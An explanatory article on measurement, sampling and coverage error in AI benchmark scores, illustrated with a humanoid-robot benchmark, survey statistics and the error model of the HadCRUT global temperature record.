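# Measurement, sampling and coverage uncertainty in AI benchmark scores

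## What a benchmark score is an estimate of

An AI benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with rules for scoring how a system does on them. Developers use benchmark scores to compare models, and buyers and regulators use them to judge what a product can do. Most of these people want to know how well a system performs beyond the benchmark's particular tasks, and the score is an estimate of that wider performance. The estimate can be wrong because of errors in producing or grading the answers, because other tasks of the same kind would have given a different score, or because the benchmark leaves out kinds of task that matter.

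### A test with 100 episodes

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) that OpenAI's language model GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes with a simulated humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. The robot had 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model wrote and ran the code that directed the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced (Laurente-Ticong, *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*). The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, loading a dishwasher and watering plants. For each task, the model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and code it had written, and then ten scored episodes. Each scored episode took place in a new scene, with a different room, lighting and task details.

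If Artificial Analysis ran the same 100 scenes again, the count would probably not be exactly 61. Language models usually generate their output partly at random, so the code would differ a little between attempts, and a box that stayed between the robot's palms the first time might slip the second. All ten scored episodes of a task also start from a copy of the same notes, so if the practice were repeated too, different notes could shift all ten results together. Repeating only the scored episodes would not show this variation.

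Different scenes of the same tasks could also have changed the result. Each chess episode has its own mate-in-one puzzle, and each abacus episode has its own sum. Ten other puzzles might have been slightly easier, or might have had the decisive piece where the robot's hand could not easily reach it.

Different tasks could have changed it far more. Astra was perfect on the toy piano, the abacus and a conveyor task, and all nine models in the test succeeded in every episode of a walking task. No model put a single piece of laundry into the washing machine. If a second chore as hard as the laundry replaced the piano, Astra's score would fall from 61 to 51. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a real case of this kind. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, briefly led RoboDojo, an academic benchmark with 42 simulated tasks. It did very well on tasks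 that needed some general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise handling, where specialized robot models were better. Another model might have led if the benchmark had included a couple more tasks that required precise handling.

### Some statistical terms

An item is one question or task in a benchmark, together with the rule for scoring it. In the humanoid test, each scored scene is an item, so there are 100 items in ten groups. A run is one attempt by a model at an item. Astra had one run at each item. A grader turns an attempt into a score. It can be an answer key, a test program, a person or another language model, which is usually called a judge.

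The scoring rule is part of the item, so changing it changes what the score measures. For the coffee task, success means getting at least 150 ml of water through the dripper and spilling no more than 5%. Artificial Analysis also gives partial credit for incomplete attempts, which makes Astra's score 71 instead of 61. Both scores can be correct, since 61 averages only full successes and 71 averages credit that includes partial progress.

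The mean score is the sum of the item scores divided by the number of items. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. When each score is either 1 or 0, the variance equals p(1 − p), where p is the share of successes. Astra's share is 0.61, so its variance is 0.61 × 0.39, or about 0.238. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate. For the mean of n independent results it is √(variance/n), which for Astra's 100 items is √(0.238/100), or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the mean, here from 51% to 71%. If the assumptions behind the formula hold and the whole procedure is repeated many times, about 95% of such intervals will contain the true value.

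Bias is an error that keeps the same direction when the test is repeated, so it does not average out. *UniCode* (2025), a paper about testing models on programming tasks, contains a worked example. A model solves 80% of the sound tasks, 6% of all tasks are faulty, and the model passes half of the faulty ones. Its expected score is then 0.94 × 0.80 + 0.06 × 0.50, or 78.2%, which is 1.8 points too low. With 500 tasks, the 95% interval extends 3.6 points to either side, so the bias is easy to overlook. With 5,000 tasks, the interval extends only 1.1 points to either side, so it looks much better but will usually miss the true 80%.

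### Four quantities and three errors

At least three different values could be called "true", so the word needs more care than it usually gets. With the observed score, that makes four quantities.

S is the observed score, the number that the evaluator computed.

B is benchmark accuracy, the model's expected score on exactly the items in the benchmark. This is the average score it would get over endless runs on those items, under the stated conditions and with correct grading. Those conditions include any control software, so a value of B applies to the model and that software together. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra, operating physical robot arms, had to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in 10 of 10 with a modified version.

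G is generalized accuracy, the model's expected score over the larger population of items similar to those in the benchmark. The distinction between B and G comes from *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as AI 800-3. The report also applies the distinction to 22 language models.

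T is performance over the target domain, the whole set of weighted tasks that someone wants to use the score to draw a conclusion about. For a company that wants a robot for a hotel laundry, tasks involving washing machines carry nearly all the weight and tasks involving toy pianos carry none.

The total error of the score as an estimate of T then splits into three parts:

S − T = (S − B) + (B − G) + (G − T)

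The first part is measurement error, which comes from run variation, graders, answer keys and test settings. The second is sampling error, which comes from using these particular items rather than others like them. (A language model's random sampling of words counts here as a source of measurement error, not sampling error.) The third is coverage error, which comes from tasks that are missing or wrongly weighted. Compilers of global temperature records have published separate estimates of comparable errors for about twenty years.

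The following numbers are invented, apart from the 61. All are percentages or percentage points.

| | S | B | G | T | S − B | B − G | G − T | S − T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 41 | +2 | +3 | +15 | +20 |
| Case 2 | 61 | 67 | 67 | 61 | −6 | 0 | +6 | 0 |

In the first case, the runs were a little lucky, the scenes were a little easier than most, and the real chores are much harder than the simulated ones. The score is 20 points too high, and 15 of those points are coverage error.

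In the second case, the score equals the target performance only because two errors happen to cancel. An over-strict grader rejects work that was good enough, which lowers the score by six points, and the benchmark leaves out hard tasks, which raises it by six. Repairing the grader would raise the score to 67 and increase the total error from zero to six points, even though the test would have improved. When a score matches real performance because errors cancel, the match may not hold after the benchmark is revised or for the next model.

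### What the data can and cannot reveal

The identity holds whatever the numbers are, because B and G are each added once and subtracted once. It therefore contains no information about how large the terms are. The 100 humanoid results give S, and estimating anything else requires more data or an assumption.

Repeated runs on the same items reveal only the random part of measurement error. To find errors that a grader makes consistently, somebody has to check its scores against judgments they trust. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, puts consistent mis-scoring ahead of all other failures because it makes the scores on the observed answers wrong before anyone tries to extend the result to new cases.

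To account for sampling error, the evaluator needs some reason to treat the items as typical of their kind. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) discusses how to infer the expected error of a prediction model, such as an image classifier, on new data from its average error on test data from the same source. It gives three conditions that together justify this inference: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. Weaker conditions may also justify it.

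The first condition fails when a model has learned the test items. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Validity* describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose items came from a popular tutorial site that was also in the training data of the best-scoring models. The scores are stable across repeat runs. In this report's terms, S is close to B, but B is far above G, so the sampling error is a bias that repeat runs cannot reveal.

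The second condition fits the humanoid test poorly. The standard error of 4.9 points treats the 100 episodes as independent draws from one pool, but they are ten episodes from each of ten tasks. Astra succeeded in every episode of four tasks, in none of the laundry episodes, and in 21 of the 50 episodes of the other five tasks. If the ten tasks stay fixed and only the scenes change, applying the same formula task by task gives a standard error of at most about 3.5 points, leaving aside the shared notes. Both calculations use the same data but assume different ways of repeating the test.

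According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, the usual standard error formula (the standard deviation of the item results divided by the square root of the number of items) gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy. Its intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy because they allow for a change of items, and the benchmark's items are fixed. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark even when the data don't show which is better on the wider population of similar questions.

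The boundary between sampling error and coverage error depends on how the evaluator describes the population, and G is undefined without that description. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a case in which researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by following the original collection procedure. Well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, although their ranking held. The researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets of images were collected. The drop is sampling error if the new images count as the same kind of item and coverage error if they count as a slightly different kind, but the total error is the same either way.

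Coverage error is the hardest to estimate from a benchmark's own data, since the missing tasks have no results. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, proposes a framework called "total evaluation error", after the total survey error of opinion research. It divides the variance of a score among items, prompts, judges and other sources. Messing leaves out whether the judges are correct and whether the benchmark covers what it should, because checking either requires outside data.

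Three terms taken from three different studies can be added up only if B is the same quantity in the first and second brackets, with the same model, controls and scoring rule. The same applies to G. Reynolds makes the general version of this argument. One study may show that a benchmark result holds for further questions of its type, and another that a product works in a law firm. Both may be sound, but their results can't be combined in this way, because the first concerns a bare model and the second a tool with document search and a lawyer checking the output.

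### The purpose decides which terms count

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from January 2026, has three groups of practices and begins with defining an evaluation's objective and choosing benchmarks to suit it. The identity gives a reason for starting there, because T depends on what somebody wants to conclude, and for some conclusions one or two of the terms are zero by definition.

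If a licensing office requires only correct answers to a fixed list of questions, the target domain is that list, so T, G and B are the same number and only measurement error remains. A claim about a skill also covers questions that were not in the test. For example, the claim that a model can carry out one-move checkmates with a simulated hand is about all such puzzles. T then equals G, and both measurement and sampling error apply.

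A claim about real work needs all three terms, and the support is usually weakest for the last. Reynolds observes that the same benchmark result can be good evidence about further items from the same template and weak evidence about open-ended professional work. Medical educators have the same problem with training simulators. As Cook and Hatala (2016) remark in *Validation of educational assessments*, they usually want to know how learners would do with patients rather than in the simulation. Cook and Hatala follow a scheme by Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, that goes from the performance to a score, from the score to performance across the test domain, and from there to real life. These steps closely match the three errors. Kane adds a fourth step, from real-life performance to a decision, which the identity does not contain. Someone who knew T exactly would still have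 to decide whether a robot that fails that often is worth having.

Whether more testing helps also depends on the purpose. Using 1,000 scenes instead of 100 would reduce the simple standard error of Astra's success rate from 4.9 points to about 1.5. This would make a claim about these ten simulated tasks more precise, but a claim about housework would still be limited by the difference between those tasks and the work of a household, which more scenes would not reduce.

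## How global temperature records separate their errors

A global temperature record estimates how much the Earth's surface has warmed or cooled, using thermometers in a limited number of places. Its errors resemble those of a benchmark score. Thermometers can misread, a few stations have to represent a large area, and some regions have no stations. The comparison has limits, partly because the Earth's surface is mapped and there is no equivalent map of the tasks people care about.

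HadCRUT, one of the main global temperature records, begins in 1850. The UK Met Office's Hadley Centre produces it with the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. *Uncertainty estimates in regional and global observed temperature changes* (Brohan, Kennedy and colleagues, 2005) estimated each kind of error in the third version separately. HadCRUT5 followed in 2021, and *An updated assessment of near-surface temperature change from 1850* (Morice, Kennedy and colleagues) describes its revised error model in full.

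### From thermometer readings to a global mean

Each land station's readings are first averaged over the month. The compilers then subtract the station's normal, which is its average for the same calendar month over 1961–1990, to get an anomaly. If a valley station averages 14.2°C one July and its normal is 13.4°C, its anomaly is +0.8°C. A nearby hill station that averages 7.9°C against a normal of 7.3°C has an anomaly of +0.6°C.

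Next, the compilers divide the globe into boxes of 5° latitude by 5° longitude and average the station anomalies in each box. The average for the box containing the two stations is +0.7°C. Using anomalies makes this average less sensitive to changes in the station network. If the hill station closed, the average of the raw temperatures would jump from about 11°C to 14.2°C with no change in the weather, but the average anomaly would move only from 0.7°C to 0.8°C.

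Boxes over the ocean use sea-surface temperatures from ships and buoys, and coastal boxes combine land and sea values. The last step is to average all the boxes, weighted by area. A box covers up to 314,000 square kilometres near the equator but about 63,000 at 80° north, according to the Climate Data Guide's *Global land-ocean surface temperature data*, so the equatorial box counts about five times as much. HadCRUT averages each hemisphere separately and then takes the mean of the two, which stops the better-observed northern hemisphere from dominating.

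### Station, sampling and bias error

Station error is the error in one station's monthly anomaly. A single thermometer reading has a random error of about 0.2°C. A monthly average uses at least two readings a day, about 60 in total, which reduces the random error to 0.2/√60, or about 0.03°C.

A much larger part of station error comes from adjustments. Stations move, often from a town to an airport outside it, and their instruments or reading times change. Compilers and national weather services adjust the records to remove the resulting jumps, but the adjustments are inexact and some jumps go unnoticed. Brohan and colleagues estimated the remaining error at 0.4°C per station, using 763 known adjustments. Large adjustments were common among these and very small ones rare, presumably because small jumps are hard to detect. They assumed that all the adjustments needed, whether found or not,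 follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.75°C, which fits the large known ones well. The part of the curve that the known adjustments don't account for has a standard deviation of 0.4°C. This figure is therefore an estimate of undetected errors, and it depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

The normal has an error too, because 30 Julys are only a sample of the local weather. If a station's July averages vary with a standard deviation of 2°C, the error is 2/√30, or 0.365°C. Independent errors combine by adding their squares, so this station's total error is √(0.03² + 0.4² + 0.365²), or about 0.54°C with or without the 0.03°C thermometer error.

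Sampling error would remain even if every station were perfect, because a few points don't give the exact average of a whole box. The formula in Brohan and colleagues is:

SE² = σ²r(1 − r) / (1 + (n − 1)r)

SE is the standard error of the box average due to sampling. σ² is the average variance of the anomalies at the box's stations, so σ is roughly the standard deviation at a typical station. (The paper calls σ² a standard deviation in the text below the formula, but its appendix correctly treats it as a variance.) The number of stations is n, and r is the average correlation between pairs of stations in the box. If the stations always rose and fell together by the same amount, r would be 1 and a single station would be enough.

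With σ = 2°C and r = 0.8, SE² for one station is 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.64, so the standard error is 0.80°C. With five stations, SE² is 0.64/4.2 and the error is 0.39°C. Twenty stations reduce it to 0.20°C. A higher correlation can help as much as more stations. With r = 0.95, the error for one station is 0.44°C.

The formula comes from Jones and colleagues (1997), who write it with the grid-box variance, the variance the box average would have with unlimited stations, in place of σ²r. Both equal 3.2 here, so the result is the same. The appendix of Brohan and colleagues gives another expression, σ²(1 − r)/n, for the plain average of the stations. It gives an error of 0.89°C for one station and 0.40°C for five, so the choice of formula matters mainly where stations are few.

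Bias error affects many stations in the same direction. Growing cities warm the stations inside them, and Brohan and colleagues allow 0.0055°C per decade from 1900 for this effect. The allowance is one-sided because urban growth may make recent readings too warm but not too cool. They also allow for error from early thermometer shelters, which they put at 0.2°C in the tropics before 1930, falling to zero by 1950. If a whole country replaced its shelters at the same time, comparing neighbouring stations would not reveal the change. At sea, crews first measured water temperature in wooden buckets, then in canvas ones, and later at engine cooling-water inlets. Correcting for these changes requires an estimate of which methods ships were using in each period.

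### Why persistent errors matter most for trends

Brohan and colleagues give a combined error for each box but call it less useful than the separate components, because most people average many boxes or months and averaging affects the components differently. The table uses the numbers above and, for simplicity, treats each error as either fully shared or fully independent. All values are in °C.

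| Error | Initial size | Average of 100 places | Average of 120 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer readings, one station | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Sampling, box with five stations | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Adjustments, one station | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Early tropical shelters | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

An adjustment to a station's record typically applies for nearly 40 years, and its error stays the same over that period. Ten more years of readings from that station therefore do not reduce the error. Averaging across stations does reduce its effect, because adjustment errors at different stations are mostly unrelated. Averaging over more years or more stations does not reduce a bias that all stations share.

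A trend is a comparison between periods, so the most harmful errors last for years and then change. Suppose a station moved in 1950 and the adjustment for the move is wrong by 0.4°C. In a comparison of the 1940s with the 1960s, random reading errors contribute about 0.004°C, while the wrong adjustment contributes the full 0.4°C, which would look like a trend of 0.2°C per decade. If the station had never moved and its thermometer had always read 0.4°C too high, the error would cancel because it would be in both the readings and the normal.

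In the smoothed global series of HadCRUT3, the uncertainty is larger in the 1920s than in the 1850s, although the 1920s have far more observations. Ships of the 1920s used uninsulated canvas buckets, which produced larger biases than the earlier wooden ones. The extra observations reduced the random errors, but these were already small in averages over such long periods. A bias shared between regions has less effect on comparisons between them. For much of the record, the temperature difference between the two hemispheres is more certain than the temperature of either one, because much the same bias affects both.

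### Errors grouped by correlation

HadCRUT5 applies this reasoning in its equations. For grid box s in month t, the version without statistical infilling has the error model:

T̂(s,t) = T(s,t) + ε_b(s,t) + ε_p(s,t) + ε_u(s,t)

T̂ is the estimated anomaly and T is the true one. The bias term ε_b covers errors that span large areas and long periods, such as those left after correcting for ships' measuring methods. It also covers errors in the station adjustments. The partly correlated term ε_p covers errors shared by only some boxes. For example, a ship's thermometer that reads too warm affects every box the ship crosses that month. The uncorrelated term ε_u covers errors that are independent from box to box and month to month.

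An average over the globe or a region needs one more term:

T̂(t) = T(t) + ε_b(t) + ε_p(t) + ε_u(t) + ε_c(t)

The first three errors are what remains of the box errors after averaging. The coverage error, ε_c, comes from boxes with no data, so it doesn't apply to a single box that has data.

Dividing a benchmark score's error into measurement, sampling and coverage error groups errors by origin, while these equations mostly group them by how they correlate. The term ε_u therefore contains both thermometer error and the sampling error within a box. Morice and colleagues chose this grouping so that users can calculate the errors of averages correctly. If m boxes each have an error of size e, and every pair of errors has correlation c, the error of their average is e√((1 + (m − 1)c)/m). For 100 boxes with errors of 0.4°C, this is 0.04°C when c is zero and 0.4°C when c is one. A correlation of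 only 0.1 gives 0.13°C, more than three times the value for independent errors.

### What the 200 versions represent

HadCRUT5 is an ensemble of 200 complete versions of the temperature record, each of them possible given what the compilers know about the errors. To make a version, they choose plausible values for the uncertain quantities and apply them throughout the record. For instance, ships switch from wooden to canvas buckets abruptly in some versions and gradually in others. A version may therefore be slightly too warm for a whole decade, as a real bias would make it. If the compilers instead added separate random noise to every month, the noise would mostly average out over that decade and the record would look too certain.

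A researcher can find the uncertainty of a trend by calculating the trend in each of the 200 versions of the temperature record and taking the range that contains the middle 190 results. The researcher then doesn't have to work out by hand how the errors of different years are related. All the versions use the same thermometer readings, so they aren't independent measurements, and averaging them can't remove an error they all share.

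The range also covers only the errors that vary between versions. According to the Met Office Hadley Centre's *HadCRUT5*, the non-infilled ensemble represents uncertainty about sea measurement methods, station adjustments and urban warming, so users have to add measurement, sampling and coverage uncertainty themselves or use the published totals. The infilled ensemble also includes measurement and sampling error and the uncertainty of the infilling. The Met Office Hadley Centre's *HadCRUT.5.1.0.0 Data Download* provides each uncertainty component as separate monthly and annual series for both datasets.

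### How to estimate the error from missing regions

Empty boxes have no readings, so the compilers remove the same boxes from a complete map and check how the result changes. The complete maps come from a reanalysis, which combines a weather model with many kinds of past observations to estimate conditions everywhere. Brohan and colleagues used an American reanalysis covering more than 50 years. HadCRUT5 uses ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-range Weather Forecasts.

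To estimate the coverage error for January 1900, the compilers take the ERA5 map for each January from 1979 to 2018, delete the boxes that have no HadCRUT data for January 1900, and compare the global mean before and after. If the complete map for one January gives +0.50°C and the map with gaps gives +0.42°C, the gaps caused an error of −0.08°C. The error for another January might be +0.05°C. The spread of these differences over all the years is the estimated coverage error. For annual means, the compilers average the maps over each year before applying the gaps.

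The method works for any region, and Brohan and colleagues point out that its result is independent of the other errors, which makes the total easy to calculate. But it assumes that temperatures varied across the globe in 1900 much as they have since 1979, and that the reanalysis is realistic where there are few observations. The result also depends on which reanalysis is used. Switching to ERA5 typically widened the uncertainty for the northern hemisphere, while the southern values stayed similar or fell slightly.

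Morice and colleagues report that earlier assessments of HadCRUT found sparse coverage to be the largest source of uncertainty on monthly to decadal scales, larger than changes in measuring methods. Adding stations does not necessarily reduce coverage uncertainty. Between the fourth and fifth versions of the land data, usable stations rose from 4,842 to 7,983, but the number of grid-box values rose by only 9%, because most of the new stations were in regions that already had some.

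### Filling in the Arctic

Leaving a box blank has the same effect on a hemisphere's mean as filling it with the average of the observed boxes there. This causes little error if the missing regions behave like the rest, but the Arctic, where data are sparse, has warmed much faster. Suppose 95% of an area has data and warmed by 1°C, while the remaining 5% has none and warmed by 3°C. The observed average is 1°C, but the true average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 3, or 1.1°C.

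The main version of HadCRUT5 fills such gaps with a statistical method called Gaussian process regression, which relies on the tendency of nearby places to have similar anomalies. The compilers measured how quickly this similarity fades with distance in 360 monthly maps from 1961 to 1990. The method then estimates each box from the available observations, giving more weight to nearby and reliable ones. It also revises boxes that already have data, since the observed values may be poor. HadCRUT5 treats sea ice as land, so estimates there draw on Arctic weather stations instead of water temperatures from beyond the ice.

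The estimate for a box far from any observation moves towards the average of the observed regions, which may be wrong for that box. In tests on climate model simulations, this shifted the global mean towards northern temperatures when southern data were scarce. Morice and colleagues therefore leave a box blank if the observations reduce the variance of its estimate by less than a quarter. With a single error-free observation, the fractional reduction equals the square of the correlation between the observation and the box, so that correlation must be at least 0.5. The global and hemispheric means hardly changed when they varied the variance threshold between 0.1 and 0.5.

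The infilled version has a simpler equation for each box, T̂(s,t) = T(s,t) + ε_a(s,t), in which ε_a combines the errors of the observations and the infilling. Averages still have a coverage term, but it now refers only to the boxes that remain blank:

T̂(t) = T(t) + ε_a(t) + ε_c(t)

Infilling raised the estimate of recent global warming by up to 0.1°C, according to the Climate Data Guide. A revision of the sea-surface data, which used buoys to correct ship measurements, added about another 0.1°C. There is good evidence that the extra Arctic warming is real. Morice and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Cowtan and Way, who filled the gaps in HadCRUT4 using satellite estimates of temperatures higher in the atmosphere. Cowtan and Way also found strong warming at high latitudes, using data that did not depend on distant weather stations.

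In the 21st century, the infilled global series lies above the upper 95% limit of HadCRUT4. That limit already allowed for missing regions, but only by widening the range around the old estimate without shifting the estimate. By then, the missing Arctic data were making the old estimate too low year after year. Together with the ship biases, this put the improved estimate outside the old range.

Infilling helps much less where there are few nearby observations. It narrowed the uncertainty for the southern hemisphere far more after regular monitoring began in Antarctica in the 1950s than before. With the gaps partly filled, the corrections for measuring methods become a prominent source of uncertainty over periods of several years. The ensemble is about as wide in the 1940s as before the 1870s, but the spread in the 1940s comes mainly from doubts about how ships measured water temperature,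 while the earlier spread comes mainly from the lack of observations.

### What the error model leaves out

The Climatic Research Unit's *2025 global temperature report* puts 2025 at 1.41°C above the 1850–1900 average, with a range of 1.32°C to 1.49°C. Such a range can include only errors that someone has thought to model. Brohan and colleagues say a definitive assessment of uncertainty is impossible because an unknown error may always have affected the data. They also left out a known error from the replacement of standard thermometer shelters with ventilated ones, because the change was too recent for them to measure its effect.

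Morice and colleagues say that the sea-surface component may understate some shared errors. It does not explicitly account for errors common to a national shipping fleet, or for reports that lack a ship's call sign and so can't be traced to one vessel. The infilling method uses one pattern of variability for all land areas and another for all seas, ignoring differences between regions and seasons.

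The largest omission is structural uncertainty, which comes from the choice of method. Teams that make different reasonable choices get different records, and one team's 200 versions may not include the other teams' results. Morice and colleagues mention a 2017 comparison in which sea-surface records differed by more than their stated uncertainties. The global means of the main records still agree well and generally lie within the HadCRUT5 range. This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than the number of records suggests, because several share the same sea-surface data.

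Revisions since 2024 have changed both the temperatures and the error estimates. Sandford (2025), in *HadSST.4.1.0.0 release notes*, describes a complete rewrite of the sea-surface temperature software. The scientific method stayed the same, but bug fixes changed the bias corrections for 1945 to 1980. Sandford and Rayner (2026), in *Addressing the World War 2 Warm Anomaly in HadSST.4.2.0.0*, dealt with a remaining warm bias in the wartime data and linked it to the corrections for engine-room measurements. An earlier release of the combined record fixed an error in the uncertainty calculation. According to the Met Office Hadley Centre's *HadCRUT.5.0.2.0 (previous version)*, the software had kept the shelter uncertainty outside the tropics at 0.1°C for too long and then dropped it abruptly to zero. The fix slightly narrowed the published uncertainty range for 1900 to 1930.

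## Random variation from repeated runs and from the choice of items

Random errors in a benchmark score come from variation between runs and from the choice of items. Averaging reduces these errors, and an evaluator can estimate their size from the results on individual items, as long as those items are a fair sample of the kind being tested. The formulas are standard in survey and experimental statistics, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets them out for language models.

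### How the variance splits

Let x be the model's true success rate on an item, the share of correct answers it would give over endless runs. Its score on one run is s = x + ε, where ε is the luck of that run and averages zero. Call the variance of this luck σ², which can differ from item to item. Because the luck averages zero on every item, it is uncorrelated with x, and the two variances add:

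Var(s) = Var(x) + E(σ²)

E(σ²) is the run variance averaged over items. Statisticians call this result the law of total variance. If the model attempts each item K times independently, averaging the K scores divides the run variance by K and leaves x unchanged. Averaging over n independently chosen items then divides everything by n:

Var(mean) = [Var(x) + E(σ²)/K] / n

The term Var(x)/n is the variance of the sampling error, B − G. The term E(σ²)/(nK) is the variance of the random part of the measurement error, S − B. Adding items reduces both terms, but adding runs reduces only the second.

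When answers are either right or wrong, σ² equals x(1 − x), and the two variances add up to p(1 − p), where p is the average success rate. The usual standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) therefore already includes run variation when each item has one run, but you can't tell from one run per item how much of the total variance comes from each source. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how changes to prompts affect scores, used one run per item and prompt version, so it couldn't separate any run variation from the other variation within items.

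Two runs per item are enough to separate the variance between items, Var(x), from the average variance between runs of the same item, E(σ²). The variance of item averages over K runs is larger than Var(x) by E(σ²)/K, because each average still includes some random variation from the runs. If the averages over five runs have a variance of 0.20 and E(σ²) is 0.06, then Var(x) is 0.20 − 0.06/5, or 0.188.

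### How much extra runs help

Miller considers a case where the items' true success rates, x, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of x is 1/2 and the average of x² is 1/3, so Var(x) = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 and E(σ²) = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The standard errors in this table are for a test with 100 items.

| Runs per item | Variance per item | Reduction in variance | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
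| 1 | 1/4 | none | 5.0 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 1/9 | 5/9 | 3.3 |
| Unlimited | 1/12 | 2/3 | 2.9 |

Extra runs can remove at most two thirds of the variance here, and most of that reduction comes from the first few. Four runs on each of 100 items take 400 answers and give a standard error of 3.5 points. One run on each of 200 items gives the same precision with half as many answers.

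The gain from repeated runs can be much smaller on a real benchmark. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little random variation between runs to average out. The run variance was typically about a third of the item variance, whereas in Miller's example it is twice the item variance. Unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. The models ran at a fairly low randomness setting, which limits variation between runs, and extra runs would help more on a test with more problems of middling difficulty.

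New items are usually better value than new runs, unless they are expensive to write and check. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs per item for a fixed budget:

K* = √( [E(σ²)/Var(x)] × [cost of a new item / cost of a run] )

In their data, repeating runs becomes worthwhile when adding a new problem takes more resources than about 3.5 runs, and five runs per problem are best when it takes as much as about 88 runs. They recommend two or three runs per problem in a pilot even where repetition adds little precision, because the sizes of the two variances are otherwise unknown.

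### Why a lower temperature is not a remedy

A language model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses words. At zero, the model always chooses the most likely word, which in principle gives the same answer every time. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to eliminate variation between runs.

Suppose a model's success rates on a set of true/false items are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gets an item right if it previously did so 70% of the time, and always gets it wrong if its success rate was 30%. The run variance falls from 1/6 to zero, but the item variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is still 1/4, but extra runs can no longer reduce it.

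Setting the temperature to zero can also shift the score. If the items' success rates are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, their average is 2/3. Three quarters of the items have success rates above 1/2. At temperature zero these become certain successes and the rest become certain failures, so the score rises to 3/4. That score is correct for a model used at temperature zero, but it is a biased estimate for one that people will use at a higher temperature.

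*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found the same trade-off when comparing models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Run variation was larger than item variation at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed similar.

Some tests allow a better way to eliminate run variation. If the model answers a multiple-choice item with a single word and its developer gives access to the probabilities, the evaluator can use the probability of the correct answer as the item's score, which gives x directly. This method doesn't work when the model reasons at length before answering.

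### The standard error of a percentage

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Each of the 92 items is a pair of proposals, and the model has to pick the one that an experienced researcher rated higher. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, with 60% correct. The standard error of that score is √(0.60 × 0.40/92), or 5.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%.

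The interval excludes 77%, the estimated accuracy of human researchers. It is less clear whether Fable 5 did better than guessing. A model that guessed would score 50% on average, with a standard error of 5.2 points, so two standard errors above chance is 60.4%. Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5 as narrowly above chance and the other models as within two standard deviations of chance. But they tested 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it used more reasoning. This is some evidence of real ability, although it comes from the same 92 pairs.

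The figure of 5.1 points is probably too low as well. The 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals, and some appear in as many as ten pairs. A model that misjudges one of these may get several items wrong at once. Baig and colleagues found a sign of this with another Anthropic model, Haiku 4.5, whose accuracy dropped noticeably when they excluded the pairs containing the most common proposals.

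### When the normal approximation fails

An interval of two standard errors on either side of a score relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation can be poor when there are few items or the score is near 0% or 100%. In the humanoid robot test, GPT-6.2 Astra failed all ten laundry episodes, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though ten failures don't prove that the model could never succeed.

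Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated test results for models whose true accuracy they had set. With 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they contained it even less often. The bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results, also gave intervals that were too narrow.

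One of the replacements they recommend is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. The usual method calculates the standard error from the observed score. Wilson's method calculates it from each possible true rate, and includes that rate in the interval if the observed score is within 1.96 standard errors of it. If the true rate for the laundry were 20%, the standard error for ten episodes would be 12.6 points. A score of zero would be only 1.6 standard errors away, so the interval includes 20%.

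The other recommendation is a Bayesian interval, which assumes that every accuracy is equally plausible before the test. After k successes in n items, the accuracy has a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. This table compares the methods for the laundry result and for an invented result of nine successes in ten, treating the episodes as independent.

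| Method | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | 71% to 109% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 70% to 100% |
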